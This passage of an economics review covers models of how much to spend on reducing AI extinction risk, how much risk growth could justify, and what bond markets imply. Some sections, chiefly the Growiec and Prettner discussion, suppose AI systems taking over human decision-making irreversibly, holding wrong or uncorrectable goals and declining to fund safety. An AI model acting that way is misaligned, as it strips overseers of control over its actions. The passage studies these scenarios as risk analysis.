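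| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
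| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For the last row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This is far fewer future lives than Bostrom's 10^16, but including them nearly doubles the answer.

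Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. With no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he included one future generation, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of simulations with zero spending fell to 15%. In the published version, Jones again concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

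### A problem with the units

The baseline answer fails a simple cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, even if the percentage applies only to the $56,000 that each person consumes a year. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The March 2025 version of the paper, from which the table comes, seems to measure spending in units of ten years of income but the value of life in units of one year of consumption. This would make the benefit ten times too large compared with the cost. If the value of life is also measured in ten-year units, it falls from 180 to 18, and the shortcut gives 0.18% of income a year instead of 1.8%.

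Making this correction throughout the table (dividing by five or twenty where the period has that length) reduces the best level of spending to zero in every row except the last, where it is about 4.9% of GDP a year. The best level also becomes zero in most of the simulations that ignore future generations.

The model can still justify heavy spending if the risk is higher. With the correction and the other baseline assumptions, the recommended spending is 8.3% of GDP a year for an initial risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Risks of 5% and 10% were the median answers in the 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys, though the survey question had no deadline and covered outcomes besides extinction.

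We can check without the model whether it is worth spending 1% of GDP a year. Over ten years, this would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life and with no discounting, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, and less than a hundredth if it is 10%.

### What the money would buy

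In Jones's table, optimal spending falls most when it can remove only a fifth of the risk, and second most when spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. With the corrected units and a 5% risk, either change reduces optimal spending from 8.3% of GDP to zero.

Halving the VSL matters as much as halving the share of the risk that people can remove. But the Department of Transportation's highest figure for the VSL is only about two and a half times its lowest, while the effectiveness of safety spending could be anywhere from zero to very high. Jones had no data to estimate that effectiveness. He picked 50% for both φ and ξ, and in the simulations he let φ vary from 0 to 100% and ξ from 0 to 99%. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

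It is unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praises Jones for tackling an important question without waiting for data, but points out that the cost of responding to Covid was much better defined. Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from decisions about how much AI to build. The economist Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. The main loss would then be the benefits of AI that people gave up, which Jones weighed against extinction in a separate 2024 model.

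Safety spending could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. For example, research that makes AI systems more reliable may lead companies to deploy them sooner. Jones's curve leaves out this possibility, because on it spending never raises the risk.

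On the other hand, his curve may undervalue the first few billion dollars. It assumes that every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, but people who spend sensibly start with the cheapest and most promising measures. DT Next cites a figure for current spending equal to 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. So more safety research could be an excellent investment even if spending 10% of GDP would be wasteful.

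### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Researchers usually estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from changes in risk of around one in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk 100 times as large. The difference matters because people have limited money to spend on reducing risk. Weitzman's formula for the value of removing a risk q was λq / (1 + λq). With λ at 180, removing a one-in-10,000 risk is worth 1.8% of a year's consumption, about the same as simply multiplying λ by q. Removing a 1% risk is worth 64%, while simple multiplication gives 180%. People can pay more if they spread the cost over several years. Jones's full model accounts for the limit on what people can pay, because each dollar becomes more valuable as they give up more consumption.

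The model assumes that the end of humanity is as bad as eight billion separate deaths, but both Lashkari and Chevalier question this. Extinction could be worse, because it would also destroy everything people hoped to leave behind, though Chevalier notes that the public might consider it less bad.

She looks for evidence in what governments spend on asteroids. In 2022 NASA, the American space agency, crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier's calculation runs as follows:

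1. The chance that an asteroid destroys the United States, or a substantial part of it, is about 2.4 in a million each year.
2. NASA's work has roughly halved this chance, which over ten years lowers it by 12 in a million.
3. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives on average.
4. The work cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. But the price people pay to save a life is only a lower bound on how much they value it. Airbags cost $1.2 million per life saved, which doesn't mean that American lives are worth only $1.2 million. Chevalier's inference holds only if NASA could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. She assumes this, but acknowledges that extra protection may cost more.

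The asteroid figures are better evidence of what governments do than of what people want. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of American adults said NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

A VSL also can't measure the harm from a loss of control that kills nobody. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, concentrated power and the loss of meaningful work as possible catastrophes that involve no deaths. If AI systems permanently ran the world and everyone stayed alive, Jones's calculation would show no loss. Economists would need a separate estimate of what people would pay to keep control of their future.

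### The case for a smaller programme

Shulman and Thornley consider a much cheaper programme than Jones does. They want the US government to fund better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate the total cost at under $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and calculate the benefit to Americans in five steps:

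1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
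5. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if we ignore future generations. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, and that share is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

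The first step is the weak point because Shulman and Thornley don't have evidence from which to calculate how much the programme would reduce the risk. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they find plausible. That is a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. The programme breaks even at about 0.06, so their claim leaves only a modest margin on the cautious assumptions.

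Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics. That part of the programme doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events, because a pandemic as damaging as Covid seems to happen about once a century. By one estimate, such a pandemic costs the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

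AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, this would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. It is much easier to believe that $10 billion could do this than that a tenth of GDP could remove a large part of the risk. The research could still fail or do harm, but the case for trying is strong even for someone who thinks the risk from AI is only 1%.

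Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out distant generations. If the loss of trillions of future lives counted in full, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. For example, they might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Voters would reject this, so a democratic government couldn't sustain it. A policy based on what living people would pay for their own safety is achievable, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

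### Why governments and companies underspend

Prevention can be a good investment and still go unfunded because, as Bostrom pointed out, protection from extinction is a public good. A company has even less reason than a country to pay for it. Suppose an AI company could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points for $1 billion. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $1,000 to each person. The company's 5,000 employees would gain $5 million in total, so a company that considered only them would refuse, even though 340 million Americans would gain $340 billion.

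Some measures would cost more than they are worth to any one country, even the United States. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that, on their cautious figures, is worth only $646 billion to Americans but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Chevalier warns that countries may find it harder to cooperate on AI than on asteroids, because poorer countries with more to gain from growth may take greater risks if rich ones slow down.

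In the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh describes extinction risk as depending on two stocks: dangerous capability, such as more powerful and independent AI, and defensive capacity, such as monitoring and alignment research. He says the rewards for innovation favour capability. A company that builds a more capable model can sell it, but much of the benefit from better safety research goes to its rivals and to future generations. Capability therefore tends to grow faster than defence, even if nobody wants this. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research, which would make capability more expensive and defence cheaper to produce.

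Voters do little to correct the problem. A politician who prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to, while one who responds well to a disaster gets television coverage. A single voter has almost no influence over global risks, so few people have much reason to study them. The lack of data on extinction also makes it easy to put off spending.

These incentives would lead societies to spend too little on any global danger. The size of the shortfall for AI also depends on how large the risk is and what the spending would achieve.

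### Several catastrophes at once

A government also has to decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a government can't judge large projects to prevent them one by one, because the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on what people do about the others.

Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that people have a risk aversion coefficient of 2 and value survival at 100 times their annual consumption. By Weitzman's formula, they would give up 50% of a year's consumption to remove either threat alone. They would give up about 67% to remove both, which is less than the 100% you get by adding the two amounts.

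If each project costs 40% of the year's consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Together they cost 80%, which is more than people should pay, so they should choose only one. After paying for the first, people have 60% of their consumption left and need it more, so they would give up at most another 22.5 percentage points for the second.

With very large risks, the opposite can happen, and removing one risk makes it more valuable to remove another. Suppose two threats each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other as well raises it from 50% to 100%. A government that considered the project to remove each threat alone might reject both, even though doing both would be worth the cost.

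Neither effect matters much when projects are cheap and risks are small. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would cost each American about $120 a year, which is too little to change what anyone would pay for other protection. But spending a tenth of GDP on AI safety would leave people less willing to pay for protection against pandemics or nuclear war.

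## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

People could also reduce the risk from AI by building less of it, or none, but they would lose some of its benefits. If AI could make everyone many times richer, a small chance of extinction might be worth accepting. Jones calculated how large that chance could be in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024).

### Jones's stopping rule

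In the simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. When it stops, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. If g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and c₀ is consumption today, society chooses T to maximise

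e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of survival, and the second is the utility of those who survive. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything, and gains g × c × u′(c), the value of the extra consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6, because a $10 million value of a statistical life, spread over 40 remaining years, is $250,000 a year, or about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes. A 1% risk of losing something worth six times consumption is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10%, so it is worth running. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop running the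 AI when v(c) reaches 10.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Value of a year of life | Consumption at which it reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With a coefficient of 2, for example, 7c − 1 equals 10 when c, consumption as a multiple of today's, is 11/7, or about 1.57. Consumption reaches that level after 4.5 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

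If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start the AI, whatever its risk aversion. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody knows the actual risk well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

A lower yearly risk can also lead society to accept a higher total risk. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it should run the AI for 11 years and accept a risk of about 5%.

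### Why bounded utility matters so much

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and the utility of death set at zero, the utility of consuming c is 7 − 1/c. People today, whose consumption is set at 1, have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Someone with these preferences would never accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in return for getting richer. Logarithmic utility is 6 + log c, which has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in wealth can make up for almost any risk short of certain death.

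In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the whole extinction risk at that moment. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI. In an extreme version, consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk that society should accept.

| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
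|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, or one in fourteen. This is half the one in seven above, because ordinary growth would eventually give people half the gain anyway.

Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility unappealing, and most economists studying these questions use a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1. At those values, getting richer is a poor reason to risk extinction.

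### Longer lives

The last two columns show what happens if AI also cures diseases and reduces mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Longer lives and extinction both change how many years people live, so the limit on the value of wealth doesn't apply when one is weighed against the other. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the mortality rate, which he takes to be 1% today. A steady benefit of one unit a year is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 units, at today's mortality, and 1/0.015, or about 67 units, if mortality halves. A 25% chance of extinction would bring the 67 back down to 50. Extra consumption accounts for the few percentage points of acceptable risk above 25%.

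But Jones compares AI that halves mortality with a world where mortality never improves. If people could get the same cures later from safer AI or ordinary medical research, refusing the risk would only delay the cures, and the 29% would be much too high.

### Growth that requires giving up control

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that extremely fast growth and loss of control would occur together. They reason that AI could raise growth only moderately while people make the important decisions, because human decision-making would slow everything else down. Growth of 20–30% a year would require AI to take over those decisions, and they expect such a takeover to be irreversible.

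They calculate the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that someone builds AI that can do all economically valuable work, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it has the wrong goals from the start, and p₄ that it starts with good goals but cannot correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 50%, the result is about 19%. The second term covers disasters that come long after the takeover, for example because pollution builds up or people lose any meaningful role in society.

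Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much extinction risk a government acting for everyone's welfare should accept. With a risk aversion coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, it should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, it should build the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk rose steadily with the logarithm of consumption, it should essentially never build the AI.

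With a coefficient of 2, a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction is enough to make AI not worth building at any growth or discount rate tested. However, with a coefficient of 0.7, a discount rate of 3% and growth of at least 10%, expected utility is infinite, so the government should build the AI if there is any chance of survival.

The low thresholds depend on a questionable choice of units. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and measure today's consumption as a multiple of it. Their tables imply a multiple of about 47,000. This looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

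If the multiple is 16 instead, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. The acceptable immediate risk then rises from 0.28% to about 16%, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years away to about 63. The answer therefore depends heavily on the value of life, even when economists agree about risk aversion, so their results don't show that society should reject a 1% risk.

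### When standing still is dangerous too

In Jones's models, a society without AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that dangerous technologies already exist, so stagnation isn't safe. They argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

Faster growth could lower the total risk by bringing forward technologies that make people safer and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Suppose a society has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. Growing twice as fast would shorten the stage to 50 years and reduce the total risk to about 10%.

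The second effect follows from diminishing returns to wealth. Richer people lose less by giving up a dollar and have more to protect. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption. Risk can therefore rise while a society gets rich and fall once it starts to spend heavily on safety. Economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

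The spending may have to become very large. According to Growiec and Prettner's summary of the model, the yearly risk is proportional to

C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people don't give up for safety, and ε and β are positive constants. People avoid eventual extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough. They could still get richer, since a hundredfold rise in output and a fall in x to one tenth would leave ten times as much to consume. But they would be giving up 90% of their output for safety.

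A reader of an earlier version of the model, commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, thought that halting growth for 1,000 years would bring the yearly risk close to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The reader also expected a sudden leap to the end of technological progress to be very risky, even though it would leave hardly any time for a disaster at each stage.

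The disagreement is partly about two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as people live with a technology, as with nuclear weapons. Step risk (or transition risk) comes from each new advance. Faster technological progress shortens the time people are exposed to state risk, but they still face the step risk of every advance.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. It adds both kinds of risk into a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of log 4, or about 1.39. If half of this is state risk and people take twice as long over each advance, state risk doubles, H rises to 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 87.5%. If the extra time also lets safety researchers halve every hazard, H falls to 1.04 and the chance of catastrophe is 65%. If they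 instead cut every hazard by a third, the chance of catastrophe stays at 75%.

The danger that worries Hubinger is mostly step risk, since superintelligence can't harm anyone until someone builds it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner limited their 2024 result to acceleration that affects all sectors equally, so it gives weaker support for speeding up AI in particular, especially if AI becomes more powerful faster than people learn to control it. Getting richer lowers the risk only if whoever is in charge wants to spend more on safety. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI system in control might not do so if its goals were fixed before the danger became clear.

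### Waiting when people cannot undo the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly different sectors should adopt a new technology that might prove harmful. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. Their example is schools that come to rely on language models and can't stop using them after discovering that the models harm learning.

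In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

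The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress favours slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress favours faster adoption.

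Acemoglu and Lensman reach this cautious conclusion without assuming risk aversion. In their model, society cares only about the expected total of output minus damage, but it should still wait because waiting provides information and adoption may be irreversible. Extinction is completely irreversible, which strengthens the case for waiting. But they also assume that people learn equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and experimenting in a few sectors might be better.

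In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax in each sector that covered the rest of the damage would correct this. A single tax for all sectors might not, because the sectors that do the most social harm could still adopt it first. Governments could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until they had more evidence that it was safe.

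### The value of finding out

Jones assumes that people know the yearly risk of extinction from AI. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to carry no risk or a 2% yearly risk, and that nobody can tell which. In his first model, with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, society should run the AI for about 5 years, close to the 4.5 years for a known risk of 1%. With logarithmic utility, society should never stop, because the 50% chance that the AI is safe and utility rises without limit outweighs the 50% chance of extinction.

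Now suppose people can find out which kind of AI they have before they run it. With a coefficient of 2, utility is 6 today and at most 7. Running the AI without knowing raises expected utility to about 6.09. If people find out first, they can run a safe AI forever and refuse a dangerous one, which raises expected utility to 6.5, a gain more than five times as large.

Society gives up more by waiting for this information if AI would save lives in the meantime. In Jones's second model, with a coefficient of 2, growth of 10% and mortality cut in half, society should prefer adopting AI now to never adopting it if the extinction risk is 10%, which is well below the 29% limit. But waiting ten years would be even better if this cut the risk to about 5% or less. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point.

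Jones acknowledged that delay could be best if it made AI safer. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added a choice of how long to pause. He corrected his results in August 2025 after finding that his code had sometimes missed the best answer. He now finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

Slowing research may delay progress less than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the delay when the resources used for research grow exponentially. Suppose they double every year, progress is proportional to them, and a milestone is three years away. If developers use only half of the resources, they reach the milestone after 3.9 years, not six, because the resources keep growing. A long delay would require much deeper cuts or a full stop.

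### More than one decision-maker

These calculations describe what a single decision-maker should choose on everyone's behalf. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a post that extends Jones's work, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if".

Suppose two countries each run their own AI. Each AI raises its country's consumption by 10% a year and adds 1% a year to the risk that everyone dies. If both run, each country gets 10% growth while everyone faces a 2% yearly risk, so by Jones's rule neither should start. But each country controls only its own 1%, and by the same rule 10% growth justifies adding that much. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, both would run their AI for 4.5 years, and the total risk would be about 9%.

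The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) finds that competitors may eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, but that the outcome is still often inefficient. Trust between competitors helps, and so does a large lead, which lets the leader spend more on safety and still win.

People also disagree about what risk is worth taking. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and that they seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

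Jones again models extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. If it is worse, the acceptable risks are lower than his tables show.

### People who are not yet born

Jones's second model counts future people but discounts their welfare. Giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. With a coefficient of 2, reducing the discount rate (after allowing for births) from 1% to −0.45% a year lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%.

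If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The discount rate, including mortality, is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future is worth about eleven times as much with AI. This result depends on the population growing faster permanently, because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall.

To avoid that assumption, Jones also considers a world where the same number of people are born every year, AI doubles how long they live, and nobody discounts the future. The population and total welfare eventually double, so society should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But this again assumes that society has to choose between AI now and no AI ever. If it could have the longer lives later, the welfare lost to any finite delay would be negligible compared with that of an endless future, and society should keep waiting as long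 as waiting made AI safer.

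## What financial markets and insurers can reveal about the risk

Jones and the economists who followed him assume a probability of extinction and ask what people should do about it. Others have tried to infer probabilities from market prices, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future.

### How rare disasters affect prices

Over the long run, American shares have earned several percentage points a year more than government bonds. The economist Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors demand this premium because of a small chance of economic collapse, and Robert Barro supported the idea in 2006 with data on the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. Shares lose value in a collapse, just when people most need money, so investors hold them only if they are cheap. A safe bond still pays out in a collapse, which makes it more valuable.

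Suppose that a bond and a share each pay $100 in a year, and that each costs $96 if no disaster is possible. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. If there is a 1% chance that consumption and the share's payment both halve, the prices become

bond: 96 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 4) = $98.88

share: 96 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 4 × 0.5) = $96.96

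If there is instead a 1% chance of extinction, both prices fall to $96 × 0.99, or $95.04, because nobody would be left to spend the money.

| | Bond's return if no disaster happens | Share's return if no disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster possible | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1% chance that consumption halves | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% chance of extinction | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Andrews and Farboodi draw the same distinction in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). Fear of a disaster that people survive lowers the interest rate on safe bonds, while fear of extinction raises it. In this example, a 1% chance of extinction and a one-in-300 chance of halved consumption would cancel out, leaving the bond's price unchanged.

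### A 57% chance of losing 15%

Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang used prices to estimate how often large economic disasters happen. They built a model in which sudden shocks destroy part of the economy's capital, such as its factories and buildings. They then worked out which shocks would account for American share returns, interest rates, investment and growth between 1947 and 2008. In their model, the chance that at least one shock destroys a share L or more of the capital within T years is

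1 − e^(−0.734 × T × (1 − L)^23.17)

On average, shocks arrive 0.734 times a year and each destroys 4% of capital. The fraction of shocks that destroy at least a share L of capital follows the power law (1 − L)^23.17. About 2.3% of shocks therefore destroy at least 15% of capital, so the chance of such a loss is 1.7% a year, or 57% over 50 years.

In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson extended the curve to larger losses. Over two centuries, the extended curve gives a 1.6-in-100,000 chance of losing more than half of all capital and a one-in-100-trillion chance of losing 80%. He also tried a much fatter tail, with an exponent of 6.27, which Barro and Tao Jin had estimated from past falls in consumption. This raises the chance of losing half to 85%, but the chance of losing 95% is still one in a million.

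The 85% is too high, because Hanson kept the original rate of 0.734 shocks a year. With the fatter tail, that rate implies a loss of at least 15% about every four years. If such losses have a 1.7% chance of happening each year, as Pindyck and Wang estimated, the fatter tail gives about an 11% chance over two centuries of losing half. That is still thousands of times the chance on the original curve. As with Weitzman's two climate curves, two curves can agree about moderate losses and give very different chances of extreme ones.

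Hanson accepted that markets wouldn't price in extinction, but asked how likely extinction could be if there is almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. The formula can't be used to estimate this, because (1 − L)^23.17 is zero when L is 100%, so the curve rules out total loss whatever the data are. It also measures lost capital rather than deaths, and an engineered virus could kill everyone without destroying any factories. Hanson himself noted that a power law fitted to price changes would miss very big disasters if they follow a different distribution from small ones.

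### The Ramsey rule

Interest rates offer a more direct test, because they depend on how much people want to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the Ramsey rule, which in its simplest form is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is the rate at which people discount future utility, γ is the risk aversion coefficient and g is the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders have to offer them a higher rate. People who expect to die also have less reason to save. In the formula, a yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ.

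With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either advanced AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

The effect of extinction risk is much smaller. Hubinger's 10% risk within a decade would add about one percentage point to the yield on a ten-year bond (its yearly return if the investor holds it until it pays out). A 10% risk spread over 30 years would add only about 0.35 points to the yield on a 30-year bond, and a 50% risk would add about 2.3 points. Low interest rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect imminent doom or explosive growth, but they are consistent with investors seeing a 10% chance of extinction this century.

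A sharp rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi compare "doom" with "bliss", a future so rich that nobody needs more money. Saving is pointless in both, so expecting either one has the same effect on prices.

### What interest rates have done

Real interest rates are now fairly high. According to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the yield on 30-year American inflation-linked bonds was 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. Ten-year bonds sold at auction on 30 July yielded 2.50%.

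Economists don't know γ precisely enough to infer much about the probability of extinction from these figures. With γ at 1 and ordinary growth, the Ramsey rule gives 2%, and the remaining 1.05 points on the 30-year bond would match a 27% chance of extinction within 30 years. With γ at 2, the rule gives 3%, which leaves only 0.05 points to explain.

Changes in rates avoid some of this problem. The natural real rate, which is the rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, roughly what Hubinger's estimate would add if every investor came to share it. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four daily estimates of this rate over three-day windows around major AI releases. If AI news had driven the rise, the totals should have been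 positive, but the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

Other events move these yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows large jumps after the American tariff announcements and the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

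Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predictions of general AI. In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points.

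Comparing two kinds of bond partly tests whether investors had simply come to think extinction was less likely. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day would both become worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change around the releases, so something else must have changed as well. That explanation also implies implausibly large numbers. If all 30 effects added up, investors would have cut their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction by almost three percentage points, so their estimate must have started above that.

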